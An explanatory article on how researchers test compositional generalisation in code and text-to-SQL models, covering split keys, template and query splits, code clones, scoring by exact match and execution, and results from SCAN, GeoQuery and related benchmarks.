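# Testing compositional generalisation in code models by holding out programs by surface form

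## What it means to split programs by surface form

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a programmer who knows how to sort a list and how to reverse one can sort a list and then reverse it without further teaching. To test whether a neural network that works with code has this ability, researchers train it on some combinations of parts and test it on others. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, require that no sequence of functions such as sort and filter occur in both training and test. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, also require that every atom in the test occur in training. Atoms are the smallest pieces of a program, such as single operations or grammar rules. Without this condition, a model could fail simply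 because one of the operations was missing from its training data.

Most experiments use surface form to decide whether two programs count as the same combination. A program's surface form is its text, tokens, syntax tree or sequence of operations, depending on the level of detail specified. A surface-form split divides the data so that no form occurs in both the training and test sets.

### Why a random split is a weak test

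Machine learning datasets are usually split at random, with each example assigned to training or test by chance. This is a poor way to test compositional generalisation when many programs share a pattern. Suppose ten programs share a pattern, and each has a one-in-five chance of going to the test set. All ten will land there together in about one in ten million splits. In almost every split, then, the model has trained on the pattern and only needs to fill in a different name or number.

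Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, showed how much this can matter. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs 20,910 commands in simplified English, such as "jump left twice", with the actions that carry them out. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands, their best recurrent network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on every command without "jump", and tested them on commands such as "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% right. The random split had required little new combination of parts. Even with only 2% of the commands in training, every simple command in the test set, whether alone or joined to another by "and" or "after", also appeared in the training data, eight times on average.

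Keysers and colleagues counted the patterns that training and test sets share. On a random split of SCAN, the training set covered every output pattern in the test set. On CFQ, their more varied collection of questions paired with database queries, the training set still covered 72.6% of the test set's output patterns.

SCAN's way of testing is still used, but the dataset is no longer difficult for the best systems. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% on the full task and near-perfect scores on every split.

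### Six small programs and a procedure

Three Python functions on lists will serve as a running example. The first doubles each element, the second reverses the list, and the third sorts it in ascending order.

```python
def dbl(xs): return [2 * x for x in xs]
def rev(xs): return xs[::-1]
def srt(xs): return sorted(xs)
```

Each function is an atom. Applying two different functions in order gives six programs. In Python, the second function goes on the outside, so you read the code from the inside out.

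| Program | Python | First operation | Second operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| dbl, rev | `rev(dbl(xs))` | dbl | rev |
| dbl, srt | `srt(dbl(xs))` | dbl | srt |
| rev, dbl | `dbl(rev(xs))` | rev | dbl |
| rev, srt | `srt(rev(xs))` | rev | srt |
| srt, dbl | `dbl(srt(xs))` | srt | dbl |
| srt, rev | `rev(srt(xs))` | srt | rev |

No two rows match in both of the last two columns, so all six programs have different operation sequences. Splitting any set of programs by surface form takes six steps.

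1. Choose a split key, the rule that decides which programs count as the same form. Here it could be the ordered sequence of operations.
2. Compute the key for each program and put programs with equal keys into one group. The ordered key gives six groups of one. A key that records only which operations occur, in any order, gives three groups of two.
3. Assign whole groups to training or test.
4. Check that every atom in the test programs occurs somewhere in training.
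5. Train the model on the training groups alone. Keysers and colleagues advise choosing settings such as the network's size on a random split or on part of the training data, because tuning on examples that resemble the test lets information about the test into the model.
6. Score the model on the test groups, and score the same kind of model on a random split for comparison. If accuracy is R on the random split and S on the surface-form split, the relative gap is (R − S)/R, the share of the random-split accuracy that disappears.

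The choice of key changes what the split tests. Under the ordered key, an experimenter can hold out "srt, rev" and leave "rev, srt" in training, so the model has seen the two operations together, but in the opposite order. Under the unordered key, both programs must be held out, so training contains no program that combines the two operations.

Step 3 can produce a test set of an unintended size because scikit-learn's *GroupShuffleSplit*, a standard tool for assigning groups at random, measures test size in groups, not examples. If one form accounts for half of the programs, a test set with 20% of the groups may hold more than half of the data, or far less than 20%.

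### Random groups or a chosen combination

An experimenter can assign groups of programs to the test set at random or deliberately hold out a particular combination. Bogin, Gupta and Berant (2022), in *Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard*, use both methods. Their template splits assign abstracted programs at random, and their grammar splits hold out particular structures. Shi, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Generalization and Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis*, choose all their splits deliberately. In one, they divide the operations into two families, train on programs that stay within one family, and test on programs that mix them. They compare this to training on scripts that use only TensorFlow or only NumPy, two Python libraries, and then asking for code that uses both. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*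 (2026) reuses their splits for programs on lists.

In the running example, a random split can hold out any two of the six programs, which gives 15 possible splits. In three of them, the two test programs share a first operation, so that (say) srt never comes first in training. In another three they share a second operation, and in three more they use the same two operations in opposite orders. All 15 splits hold out a third of the programs and pass the atom check, since every operation still occurs in at least two training programs, but they pose different problems. Pruthi and colleagues find that accuracy falls as the positions and neighbours of each operation in the test differ more from those in training. Averaging over many random splits estimates accuracy on a typical unseen form, but the result of a deliberately chosen split applies only to the forms it holds out.

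Results on SCAN show how much the gap depends on which command is held out. Lake and Baroni repeated their "jump" experiment with "turn left", again showing the command only by itself in training. The network that did best overall had scored 99.7% on the random split. It scored 0.08% on combinations with "jump", a relative gap of 99.9%, and 90.0% on those with "turn left", a relative gap of about 10%, so either result alone would mislead a reader about the network. Their explanation is that the left-turn action also appears in training as part of commands like "walk left", whereas the jumping action occurs only with "jump" alone.

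### The ladder of split keys

Split keys run from strict to loose, and each one discards everything its predecessor discards plus something more.

- *Exact text* compares programs character by character.
- *Text without comments and spacing* compares what is left after removing both.
- *Renamed identifiers* also replaces the names that the programmer made up with numbered placeholders.
- *Masked constants* also replaces numbers and strings. The result is a template, a program with placeholders for its names and constants.
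- *Sequence of operations* keeps only which operations run, and in what order.

The next table compares five Python functions with a first one, P1, which returns the three smallest elements of a list.

| | Program | First key that merges it with P1 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | `def f(xs): return sorted(xs)[:3]` | |
| P2 | `def f(xs): return sorted( xs )[:3]  # smallest` | Text without comments and spacing |
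| P3 | `def low(vals): return sorted(vals)[:3]` | Renamed identifiers |
| P4 | `def f(xs): return sorted(xs)[:5]` | Masked constants |
| P5 | `def f(xs): ys = sorted(xs); return ys[:3]` | Sequence of operations |
| P6 | `def f(xs): return heapq.nsmallest(3, xs)` | None |

A split by exact text can therefore put P1 in training and P3 in the test, so a model can solve P3 by copying P1 and renaming. This is leakage, meaning that the training data lets a model solve a test item without the ability being tested. Each looser key prevents another kind of leakage. Query-pattern splits for SQL, the standard database language, use the template key. Experiments on a domain-specific language, a small language made for one kind of task, usually use the last key, because programs in these languages are little more than sequences of operations.

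The rungs have to be defined carefully. Indentation in Python determines which lines belong to a loop, so a key that strips all spacing merges programs that do different things. Giving every name the same placeholder merges `a - b` with `b - a`, while numbered placeholders keep them distinct. If the key masks function names as well as variable names, `rev(dbl(xs))` and `srt(dbl(xs))` become the same string. All six programs of the running example then have the same form, which leaves nothing to hold out, so whoever designs the split has to decide which names to treat as atoms.

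An experimenter can instead group programs by what they do, running every program on a set of inputs and putting those with matching outputs together. P6 is then grouped with P1, because both return the three smallest elements, while P4 is no longer in the group, because it returns five. This grouping ignores how the code looks, so it is not a surface key. The difference matters because a held-out form may compute a function that training already contains. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), only 6 of 212 held-out pairs of operations computed anything new.

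### Code clones

Software engineers arrived at much the same ladder while looking for copied code. They call a pair of similar code fragments a clone and distinguish four types, which *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (Svajlenko and Roy, 2020) defines. Type 1 clones are identical apart from layout, spacing and comments, like P1 and P2. Type 2 clones may also differ in names and literal values, so this type includes both P3 and P4, which are on separate rungs of the ladder. Type 3 clones have whole statements added, removed or changed, like P1 and P5. Type 4 clones do the same job with dissimilar syntax, like P1 and P6.

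Svajlenko and Roy call the first two types well defined and the last two fuzzy, and a split based on a fuzzy type is fuzzy too. A key can test for equality for Types 1 and 2, but Type 3 requires a similarity threshold, and researchers do not agree on one. Similarity also doesn't sort programs into neat groups, because one program may resemble a second and the second a third, while the first and third have little in common. The operation key catches P5, but it would miss a copy of P1 with one extra line that prints the result.

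A trained clone detector may not be a better guard than a fixed key, because rewriting programs can make it much less accurate. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on programs altered by 51 kinds of rewriting that preserve behaviour, such as turning `a < b` into `b > a` or 5 into 2 + 3. Of the 25 combinations of detector and dataset that had started above 90% on F1, a score that penalises both missed clones and false alarms, 21 lost at least ten percentage points when the researchers combined all the rewritings.

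### Scoring the answers

Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it equals the reference answer. This suits SCAN, where each command has a single right sequence of actions, and *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) still uses it there and on three other datasets. It is too strict for ordinary code, because a model that writes P6 when the reference is P1 gets no credit for a working program. To address this problem, Bogin and colleagues loosened their matching with a few hand-written rules. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, object to matching in general, because the programs that behave the same as the reference are too numerous and varied for text comparison to recognise.

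They instead score by execution, running the generated program on test inputs and checking whether it behaves correctly. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out that such a score is only as reliable as its tests. For example, if every test list for P1 is already in ascending order, the program `xs[:3]` passes without sorting anything.

A model can also make several attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, counting the c programs that pass, and computing

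$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over problems. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n all fail. With 10 programs, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, it is 56/252, so pass@5 is about 0.78. The tempting shortcut of raising the failure rate to the fifth power gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, and the shortcut is biased in general.

Scores rise with k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues introduced, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. In a small language, a large k can make a test meaningless. A model that picked one of the running example's six programs at random on each attempt would have a 17% chance of writing a given program in one attempt and a 97% chance of writing it at least once in twenty.

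### Questions to ask of each experiment

To interpret an experiment of this kind, a reader needs to know what the researchers held out, what could leak into training, and what the score counts. For example, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, trained a language model to write Bash pipelines, one-line chains in which each text-processing command passes its output to the next. The model first learned 119 commands individually, then trained on pipelines of two to four commands.

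The split key was the unordered set of commands in a pipeline, so no reordering of a training pipeline could appear in the test. Training pipelines also excluded 30 of the 119 commands, though the model continued to practise them singly. On test pipelines of two to six commands, accuracy was 88% when every command had appeared in training pipelines, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. These figures come from three different tests, so quoting any one of them as the model's compositional ability would mislead. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) argues more broadly that the source of the difference between training and test data determines which conclusions an experiment allows.

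Between 83% and 99% of the test pipelines with three to six commands contained a two-command training pipeline as a contiguous sequence, so the 88% partly reflects familiar pairs. Pipelines made up only of the 30 commands cannot contain such a pair, so this overlap does not affect the 46%. Pretraining may still have affected that figure, because the model had already read a great deal of text and, as Pruthi and colleagues observe of pretrained models generally, the contents of that text are largely unknown.

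A model's pipeline counted as correct if its output matched the reference pipeline's on all 24 test inputs. Although the programs were split by the form of the reference pipeline, a model could therefore earn full marks with a different set of commands, including a set from training, if they produced the same output.

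## Holding out SQL query patterns

Text-to-SQL systems translate questions in everyday language into SQL database queries. These queries tend to be repetitive. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (2026) found that 13% of query templates covered 90% of the queries in a generated set of more than 20,000 questions with matching SQL, spanning 376 database designs. A system that had memorised those templates and chose well among them could answer most of the questions without composing a new query structure.

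### The question split and the query split

Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, showed that the usual way of dividing text-to-SQL data rewarded this kind of system. GeoQuery has 877 questions about US geography, but only 246 distinct queries once placeholders replace names and numbers. Advising, which they built from questions students might ask about courses, has 4,570 questions and 211 distinct queries, or nearly 22 questions per query. Researchers had been dividing such data by question, so "What length is the Ohio?" could be in the training set and "How long is the Colorado?" in the test set, although their queries differ only in the river's name.

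The question split is still useful if a dataset covers everything users will want to ask, because it measures how well a system handles new wordings. But a system that can list Professor Smith's courses and the courses that meet on Fridays should also be able to list Smith's Friday courses, and a high score on a question split is poor evidence that it can. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues therefore proposed a query split.

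1. They rewrote all queries in one style, with fields, tables and conditions in alphabetical order and with uniform spacing, capitals and table aliases.
2. They looked by hand for equivalent questions with different SQL. ATIS, a set of flight-booking questions, had 141 such groups, affecting 380 queries. They used one query from each group.
3. They replaced each value in a query with a typed placeholder such as `city_name0`. A script did most of this, and people resolved the ambiguous cases, such as a word that could name either a city or an airport.
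4. They assigned each distinct query, along with all its questions, at random to the training, development or test set.

A template here masks only the values and leaves table and column names visible. The procedure does not check that every atom in the test set also appears in training, so a column that occurs in only one query can appear in the test set but not in training.

### A baseline that only fills in templates

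The same team built a system that cannot compose at all, to show how little a question split requires. The system collects every template in the training data. Given a question, a recurrent network predicts which template to use and which words of the question belong in its slots. For "How long is the Colorado?", the network has to pick the template for river lengths and mark "Colorado" as the river.

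On a question split, the system can produce the correct query whenever the right template occurs in training. A version that always made the right choices would have scored 100% on Advising, 78% on GeoQuery and 69% on ATIS. On a query split, the system must score zero however well the network has learned, because it can only output templates from training and none of the test templates occur there.

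The next table compares this baseline with their best other network on the question split, a recurrent network that generates the query token by token and can copy words from the question. All figures are percentages except those in the second column, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Baseline, question split | Copying network, question split | Copying network, query split | Relative gap |
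|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| ATIS | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 32 | 37 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 5 | 92 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 20 | 72 |
| IMDB | 1.5 | 0 | 26 | 9 | 65 |
| Yelp | 1.2 | 1 | 12 | 4 | 67 |
| Academic | 1.1 | 0 | 81 | 74 | 9 |

On Advising the baseline beat every network that could, in principle, write new queries. It was useless on the last three datasets, where almost every question has its own query and the two splits are therefore nearly the same. (IMDB and Yelp have only about 130 questions each, so their gaps rest on very few answers.)

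The errors are more informative than the scores. On the query split of Advising, the copying network answered 675 of 705 test questions with some other query from the dataset. Its design did not force this, but it had learned to act like the template baseline. On ATIS it did this for only 68 of 347 questions, and 162 of its other answers were wrong queries that matched no template in the dataset. Some of those contained trivial errors such as an extra comma, while others recombined pieces of training queries, which is at least the right approach.

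### The relative gap

In *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020) used the query split, which they called the "program split", to study which changes to a network improve compositional generalisation. They used four of the SQL datasets, removed duplicate pairs and made the random and program splits similar in size. They scored by exact match (EM) and reported the relative gap, 1 − EM(program split) / EM(random split).

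On ATIS, the basic recurrent network scored 70.5% on the random split and 12.3% on the program split, a relative drop of about 83% (1 − 12.3/70.5 = 0.826). This may understate how much new templates reduce accuracy, because the random test set also contained 65 templates absent from training.

The table gives their averages over the four SQL datasets, in percent. The last column is the mean of the four datasets' gaps, so it differs slightly from the gap the formula gives when applied to the averages.

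| Network | Random split | Program split | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 74.9 | 10.8 | 84.6 |
| with BERT | 77.5 | 10.5 | 85.7 |
| with attention over phrases | 73.8 | 14.3 | 79.5 |
| with grammar-based output | 70.1 | 14.1 | 78.1 |
| with ELMo | 76.2 | 15.9 | 77.9 |
| with coverage | 75.3 | 17.0 | 76.2 |
| with attention supervision | 73.3 | 18.5 | 73.2 |
| with ELMo, coverage and attention supervision | 72.0 | 25.4 | 62.2 |

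ELMo and BERT are pretrained networks that represent each word based on the sentence it appears in. The most effective single change was to attention, the weights that determine how much each word of the question matters for the next piece of the query. Attention supervision trains these weights to match a word alignment computed in advance, which might pair "largest" with the SQL function `max`. Coverage records which words the network has already attended to, so the network is less likely to overlook an added condition and fall back on a familiar query. On the program split, the share of errors that copied a template from training fell from 76% for the basic network to 41% with ELMo and coverage.

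A fifth dataset, DROP, pairs questions about paragraphs of text with short programs. Twenty of its 111 templates made up 90% of the data. When Oren and colleagues allowed at most 20 training examples per template, their best network's score on the program split rose from 0.8% to 13.2%.

The relative gap needs some care as a target because it can shrink even when a model scores lower on both splits, so readers also need the two scores. On ATIS, the network with ELMo and coverage scored 74.5% and 34.4% on the two splits, a relative gap of 53.8%. Adding attention supervision lowered the scores to 71.0% and 34.3%, but the relative gap shrank to 51.7%.

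### How much the template masks

Two queries from GeoQuery, slightly simplified here, show how far the outcome depends on what the split key masks.

| Masked | Rivers through Florida | Cities in Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `SELECT river_name FROM river WHERE traverse = "florida"` | `SELECT city_name FROM city WHERE state_name = "alabama"` |
| Values | `SELECT river_name FROM river WHERE traverse = state0` | `SELECT city_name FROM city WHERE state_name = state0` |
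| Values, tables and columns | `SELECT field FROM table WHERE field = value` | `SELECT field FROM table WHERE field = value` |

The query split masks only values, so it can put one of these in training and the other in the test set. A key that also masks tables and columns keeps them together. Under that key, GeoQuery's 246 queries reduce to 98 forms. The reduction is extreme for WikiSQL, a large, automatically generated dataset with 77,840 distinct queries but only 488 forms. The form in the last row of the table accounts for more than half of the dataset. A query split of WikiSQL would hold out almost no structure.

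Oren and colleagues found that average accuracy on the development data of their four SQL datasets fell from 14.5% to 9.8% when they also masked tables and columns in the key. About a third of the score on "unseen templates" depended on this choice, which a paper may describe in only one sentence.

The choice of query language matters in the same way. GeoQuery also has a version that uses logical formulas instead of SQL. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" have the same SQL query but different formulas, so a split by formula can separate them. When Finegan-Dollak and colleagues repeated their comparison on the logical versions of GeoQuery and ATIS, the query split had little effect on accuracy. They suggest that the formulas stay closer to the wording of the question, which leaves more queries distinct and may also lead a network to learn more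 composition.

Masking values in the data that the model sees differs from masking them in the key, because it makes the task easier. One network's accuracy on the question split of Advising rose from 29% to 88% when placeholders replaced the names in the questions and queries, and the networks of 2020 all worked on data with placeholders. Hosseini, Awadallah and Su (2021), in *Compositional Generalization for Natural Language Interfaces to Web APIs*, object that a query full of placeholders cannot run. Their own dataset of requests to web services requires real values. Its templates also ignore the order of a request's parameters, much like the unordered key for the six list programs.

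### Correct queries that exact match rejects

GeoQuery includes the question of which state bordering Pennsylvania has the largest population. The reference query sorts those states by population and keeps the first. A network generated a query that finds the largest population and then selects the states that have it. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues regard the two queries as equivalent, but exact-match scoring counted the network's query as an error.

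To see how common this was, Oren and colleagues read samples of 30 wrong answers. On the program split, between 4 and 7 of the 30 were equivalent to the reference, depending on the network, and on the random split 6 were. The rates are similar, but the networks make far more errors on the program split, so exact match exaggerates the gap. For the network with ELMo, the average scores of 76.2% and 15.9% imply a relative gap of 79%. Counting a fifth of its errors on the random split and 4 in 30 of those on the program split as correct would raise the scores to about 81% and 27% and reduce the gap to about 67%. This correction is rough because the samples are small, but it is as large as the gain from most of the changes to the network.

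Running both queries and comparing their results avoids these false errors but introduces false successes, because two queries with different meanings can return the same rows, as *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) points out. For example, 1,665 queries in Spider, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset, returned nothing, so any wrong query that also returned nothing would be marked correct. For this reason, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) used a corrected version with only 231 such queries in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*.

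The two Pennsylvania queries may not be equivalent. If two states tied for the largest population, one query would return a single state and the other would return both. Li, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Context Bank*, treat this difference as a convention that each organisation has to settle for itself. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) calls judging equivalence a challenge and proposes using language models to do it.

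### Larger pretrained models

The networks of 2018 and 2020 learned to write SQL from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. By 2022, researchers could test models pretrained on large amounts of text and code. *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of using such models on GeoQuery. Fine-tuning continues training the model on the dataset. Prompt tuning leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small set of extra parameters that act as part of its input. In-context learning involves no further training and puts worked examples from the training set into the model's prompt.

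| Model | Method | Standard split | Mean of three template splits | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million parameters | Fine-tuning | 91.1 | 82.5 | 9 |
| T5, 11 billion | Fine-tuning | 92.9 | 82.5 | 11 |
| T5, 60 million | Prompt tuning | 73.6 | 68.6 | 7 |
| T5, 11 billion | Prompt tuning | 93.6 | 87.7 | 6 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | In-context | 63.2 | 30.0 | 52 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | In-context | 81.4 | 64.1 | 21 |
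| PaLM, 540 billion | In-context | 86.8 | 76.6 | 12 |

Increasing model size did not help fine-tuning. With prompt tuning, it raised accuracy on both splits but hardly changed the gap between them, and with in-context learning it closed most of the gap. On new templates, though, the smallest fine-tuned model beat the largest model using in-context learning, so the trend in the last three rows may show large models reaching accuracy that a small fine-tuned model already had on this dataset. Part of each gap may also come from the amount of data, since the standard split has 600 training questions and the template splits have about 440.

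The smallest fine-tuned model had a gap of 9%, compared with 73% for Oren and colleagues' basic network on GeoQuery, but the target language had also changed. Qiu and colleagues used a compact functional notation, in which the height of a state's highest point is roughly `elevation(highest(place in state))`. They left out SQL because it would also require the model to read a description of the database. We therefore can't tell from these numbers how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from the easier notation.

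Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, found the same trend with a better comparison. They drew prompt examples and questions from each side of a template split, which gives four combinations. The familiar condition averages the two in which examples and questions come from the same side, and the unfamiliar condition averages the two in which they come from opposite sides. Both conditions therefore include questions from both sides, so the gap between them cannot arise merely because the held-out templates are harder. This gap was smaller for larger models in all four families tested.

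They also made the task easier than it would be in practice by using the correct answer to choose the examples, so that the prompt would contain the atoms the answer needed. They describe GeoQuery as text-to-SQL data, but their prompts also use the functional notation.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Somov and Tutubalina built a template split of the corrected Spider data and scored queries by their execution results. A system that prompts GPT-4 with related examples reached 86%, against 74% for a fine-tuned T5 with 3 billion parameters and 70% for a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion. The GPT-4 system did worse on databases absent from training (77%) and on queries longer than those in training (66%). These results give no relative gap because there is no matching random split, and they can't be compared directly with the 11% from 2020 because the data and scoring differ. Still, new templates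 are clearly no longer the near-total obstacle they were.

Two 2025 reports on GeoQuery seem to contradict each other. Both include Cover-LS, a method that chooses prompt examples to cover the parts of the expected answer. *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* (2025) gives its exact-match accuracy as 71.0% on a random split and 64.1%, 46.7% and 59.9% on three template splits. These are relative drops of 10%, 34% and 16%, depending on which templates the split holds out. Kothyari, Sarawagi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse In-Context Example Selection After Decomposing Programs and Aligned Utterances*, scored by execution and found no drop. With Cover-LS, GPT-4o answered 86.3% of questions correctly on the random split and 91.6% on the template split.

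GPT-4o's better score on the template split more likely reflects easier test questions than mastery of composition. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model, also did better on that split, with 62.3% against 58.9%, and so did the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. If the questions are easier, a model can have a relative gap near zero, or below it, and still have real difficulty composing queries.

Fine-tuned models of moderate size still make many errors. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Llama 3.1 8B reached 50.4% exact match on a GeoQuery template split after ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 73.7%. Further training that rewarded the finished query, instead of each token, raised these scores to at most 52.5% and 77.9%. When the fine-tuned models were wrong, they often reproduced structures from training, as the copying network did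 in 2018.

*GLARE* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a model trained on artificial SQL templates, and separates new combinations from new atoms. The model scored 100% on two kinds of query that joined familiar fragments in new ways, such as several filters in a row. It scored 0% on five kinds of unfamiliar construct, such as SQL's functions for ranking rows, where it wrote the closest template from its training instead. All of these wrong queries ran without an error, so a user would get an answer to a different question without any warning.

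A template split records only whether a template is new, but a new template may differ from known ones in one condition or in nearly the whole query. Li and colleagues, at Google, varied how much was new. They started from a bank of about 1,500 example queries, generated test questions whose logic was partly new, and gave the model the three most similar examples from the bank. The table gives the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash in percent.

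| Test questions | Without examples | With examples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewordings of questions in the bank | 76.8 | 99.0 | 22.2 |
| About a quarter of the logic new | 78.0 | 90.0 | 12.0 |
| About half new | 76.5 | 87.0 | 10.5 |
| About three quarters new | 76.0 | 79.0 | 3.0 |
| Databases outside the bank | 74.0 | 77.0 | 3.0 |

The partly new questions were selected to keep accuracy without examples level, so growing difficulty cannot explain the decline. Once three quarters of the logic was new, examples from the same database helped no more than examples from unrelated ones. The advantage of fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on the bank rather than on other databases fell similarly, from 38 points on rewordings to 1 point when three quarters of the logic was new.

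Even so, Gemini answered about three quarters of the questions in every group without any examples. It must have learned to write those queries in pretraining, on text that may well contain the same templates, and splitting the bank cannot prevent that.

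## Why template splits differ in difficulty and rank models differently

The Cover-LS results on GeoQuery showed that accuracy can vary widely between template splits of one dataset. *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* (2021) made three template splits of GeoQuery with different random seeds. *Reinforcing Compositional Retrieval* proposes a method for choosing prompt examples, which scored 59.6%, 33.8% and 48.5% on three such splits. Each split has about 330 test questions, so the random choice of questions should move a score by only about three points, or perhaps somewhat more because models tend to get questions that share a template right or wrong together.

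The ranking of methods also depended on the split. EPR, a trained system for retrieving examples, beat the keyword-matching method BM25 on the first split (44.3% to 40.4%), tied with it on the second at 26.9%, and lost to it on the third (35.8% to 44.9%).

### Structures that training leaves out

Averaging over several splits gives a more stable score but doesn't explain why the splits vary. Bogin and colleagues looked for the cause in individual test programs. They fine-tuned four pretrained models, two sizes each of T5 and the similar BART, on many splits. The four models were either all right or all wrong on 75% to 87% of the test programs, depending on the dataset. If each model's errors had fallen at random, that figure would have been 16% to 57%. For these closely related models, difficulty depended mostly on the program and the training data.

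Their template splits follow the query split for SQL, except that they discard any split whose test set contains a symbol missing from training. The template key can be very broad. In COVR, a synthetic dataset of questions about objects in images, it masks even `and` and `or`, so a template split can't put `exists` under `and` in the test set while leaving the matching programs with `or` in training.

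A grammar split requires the grammar that generated the programs, in which each rule produces one piece of a program. The experimenter picks a pair of rules, such as those for `and` and `exists`, and moves every program that uses both into the test set. The training set still contains programs that use either rule without the other. Some of COVR's 124 grammar splits hold out a single pair of rules, while others hold out every pair that involves a particular rule.

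To predict which test programs will be hard, Bogin and colleagues draw each program as a tree, with every function above its arguments. `rev(srt(xs))` from the running example becomes:

```
start
└── rev
    └── srt
        └── xs
```

A local structure is a small connected piece of such a tree, with two to four nodes. The smallest are pairs, either a parent and its child or two neighbouring arguments of the same function (siblings). The pairs in this tree are start–rev, rev–srt and srt–xs. A program such as `or(exists(...), all(...))` would also have the sibling pair exists–all. A local structure is unobserved if it occurs in the test program but nowhere in training. If the other five programs of the running example are in training, rev–srt is the only unobserved pair.

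Bogin and colleagues conjecture that an unobserved structure makes a program hard unless training contains a similar one. Identical structures have a similarity of 1. Two structures that have the same shape and differ in one label are as similar as those two labels, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. To compare two labels, take each kind of neighbour in turn (parents, children, left siblings, right siblings), divide the number of neighbours the labels share by the number that either has, and average the results. The easiness of a program p is then

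$$e(p) = \min_{s \,\in\, p} \; \max_{t \,\in\, \text{training}} \; \text{sim}(s, t)$$

In words, find the best match in training for every local structure s in the program, then take the worst of these matches.

One of the best matches for rev–srt is rev–dbl, so its easiness depends on the similarity of srt and dbl. In the five training programs, the parents of srt are start and dbl, and those of dbl are start, rev and srt, so they share one of four. The children of srt are dbl, rev and xs, and those of dbl are rev, srt and xs, so they share two of four. No other match scores higher, so the easiness is the average of 0.25 and 0.5, which is 0.375. The unordered key also removes `srt(rev(xs))` from training, which lowers the easiness to 0.25.

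The next table shows how well easiness predicts whether most of the four models write a program correctly. It reports AUC, the percentage chance that the score ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 50. The fifth column applies the same rule to neighbouring symbols in the program's text, ignoring the tree.

| Dataset | Pairs | Up to 3 nodes | Up to 4 nodes | Neighbouring symbols | Program length |
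|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVR | 93.3 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 88.5 | 49.7 |
| Overnight, synthetic questions | 84.6 | 91.0 | 88.0 | 58.2 | 45.9 |
| Overnight, human wording | 67.9 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| Schema2QA | 78.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 43.4 |
| ATIS | 75.8 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 47.4 |

Bogin and colleagues report a range of 78.4 to 93.3, but this uses the best structure size for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results. Using pairs for every dataset gives a range of 67.9 to 93.3. The rule is weaker on human wording, as expected, since it doesn't use the question. Length has almost no predictive value.

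The rule also works for whole splits. Average easiness, computed from pairs, correlated with average accuracy at 0.79 across the COVR splits and 0.84 across 50 splits of synthetic Overnight data. What training left out therefore predicted much of the variation in accuracy between splits.

Bogin and colleagues then deliberately created difficult splits by holding out whole families of similar parent–child pairs. Average accuracy was 20% on COVR and 8% on Overnight, compared with 95% and 54% on template splits. When they held out only half of each family, accuracy on COVR was 93%, which supports the idea that similar structures help. They helped less on Overnight, where accuracy was 39%. The lowest figures show how hard a split can be rather than typical difficulty, because the team discarded splits that their own rule rated as easy.

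The models averaged 95% on the template splits of COVR, so these splits hardly tested them. The standard deviation was still 21.7 points over five splits and four models. A single failed run may have caused this, since one run near zero and nineteen near 100% would produce the same mean and spread.

### Similar atoms and different compounds

Keysers and colleagues instead build a chosen amount of novelty into the split. They want the atoms to be as common in training as in the test, and the compounds, which are the ways of combining atoms, to differ as much as possible between the two.

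Let p be a compound's share of all compounds in training, and q its share in the test. The compound divergence is

$$D_C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1} \, q_k^{0.9}$$

where the sum runs over all compounds. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no compound in common. Atom divergence has the same form, with both exponents set to 0.5.

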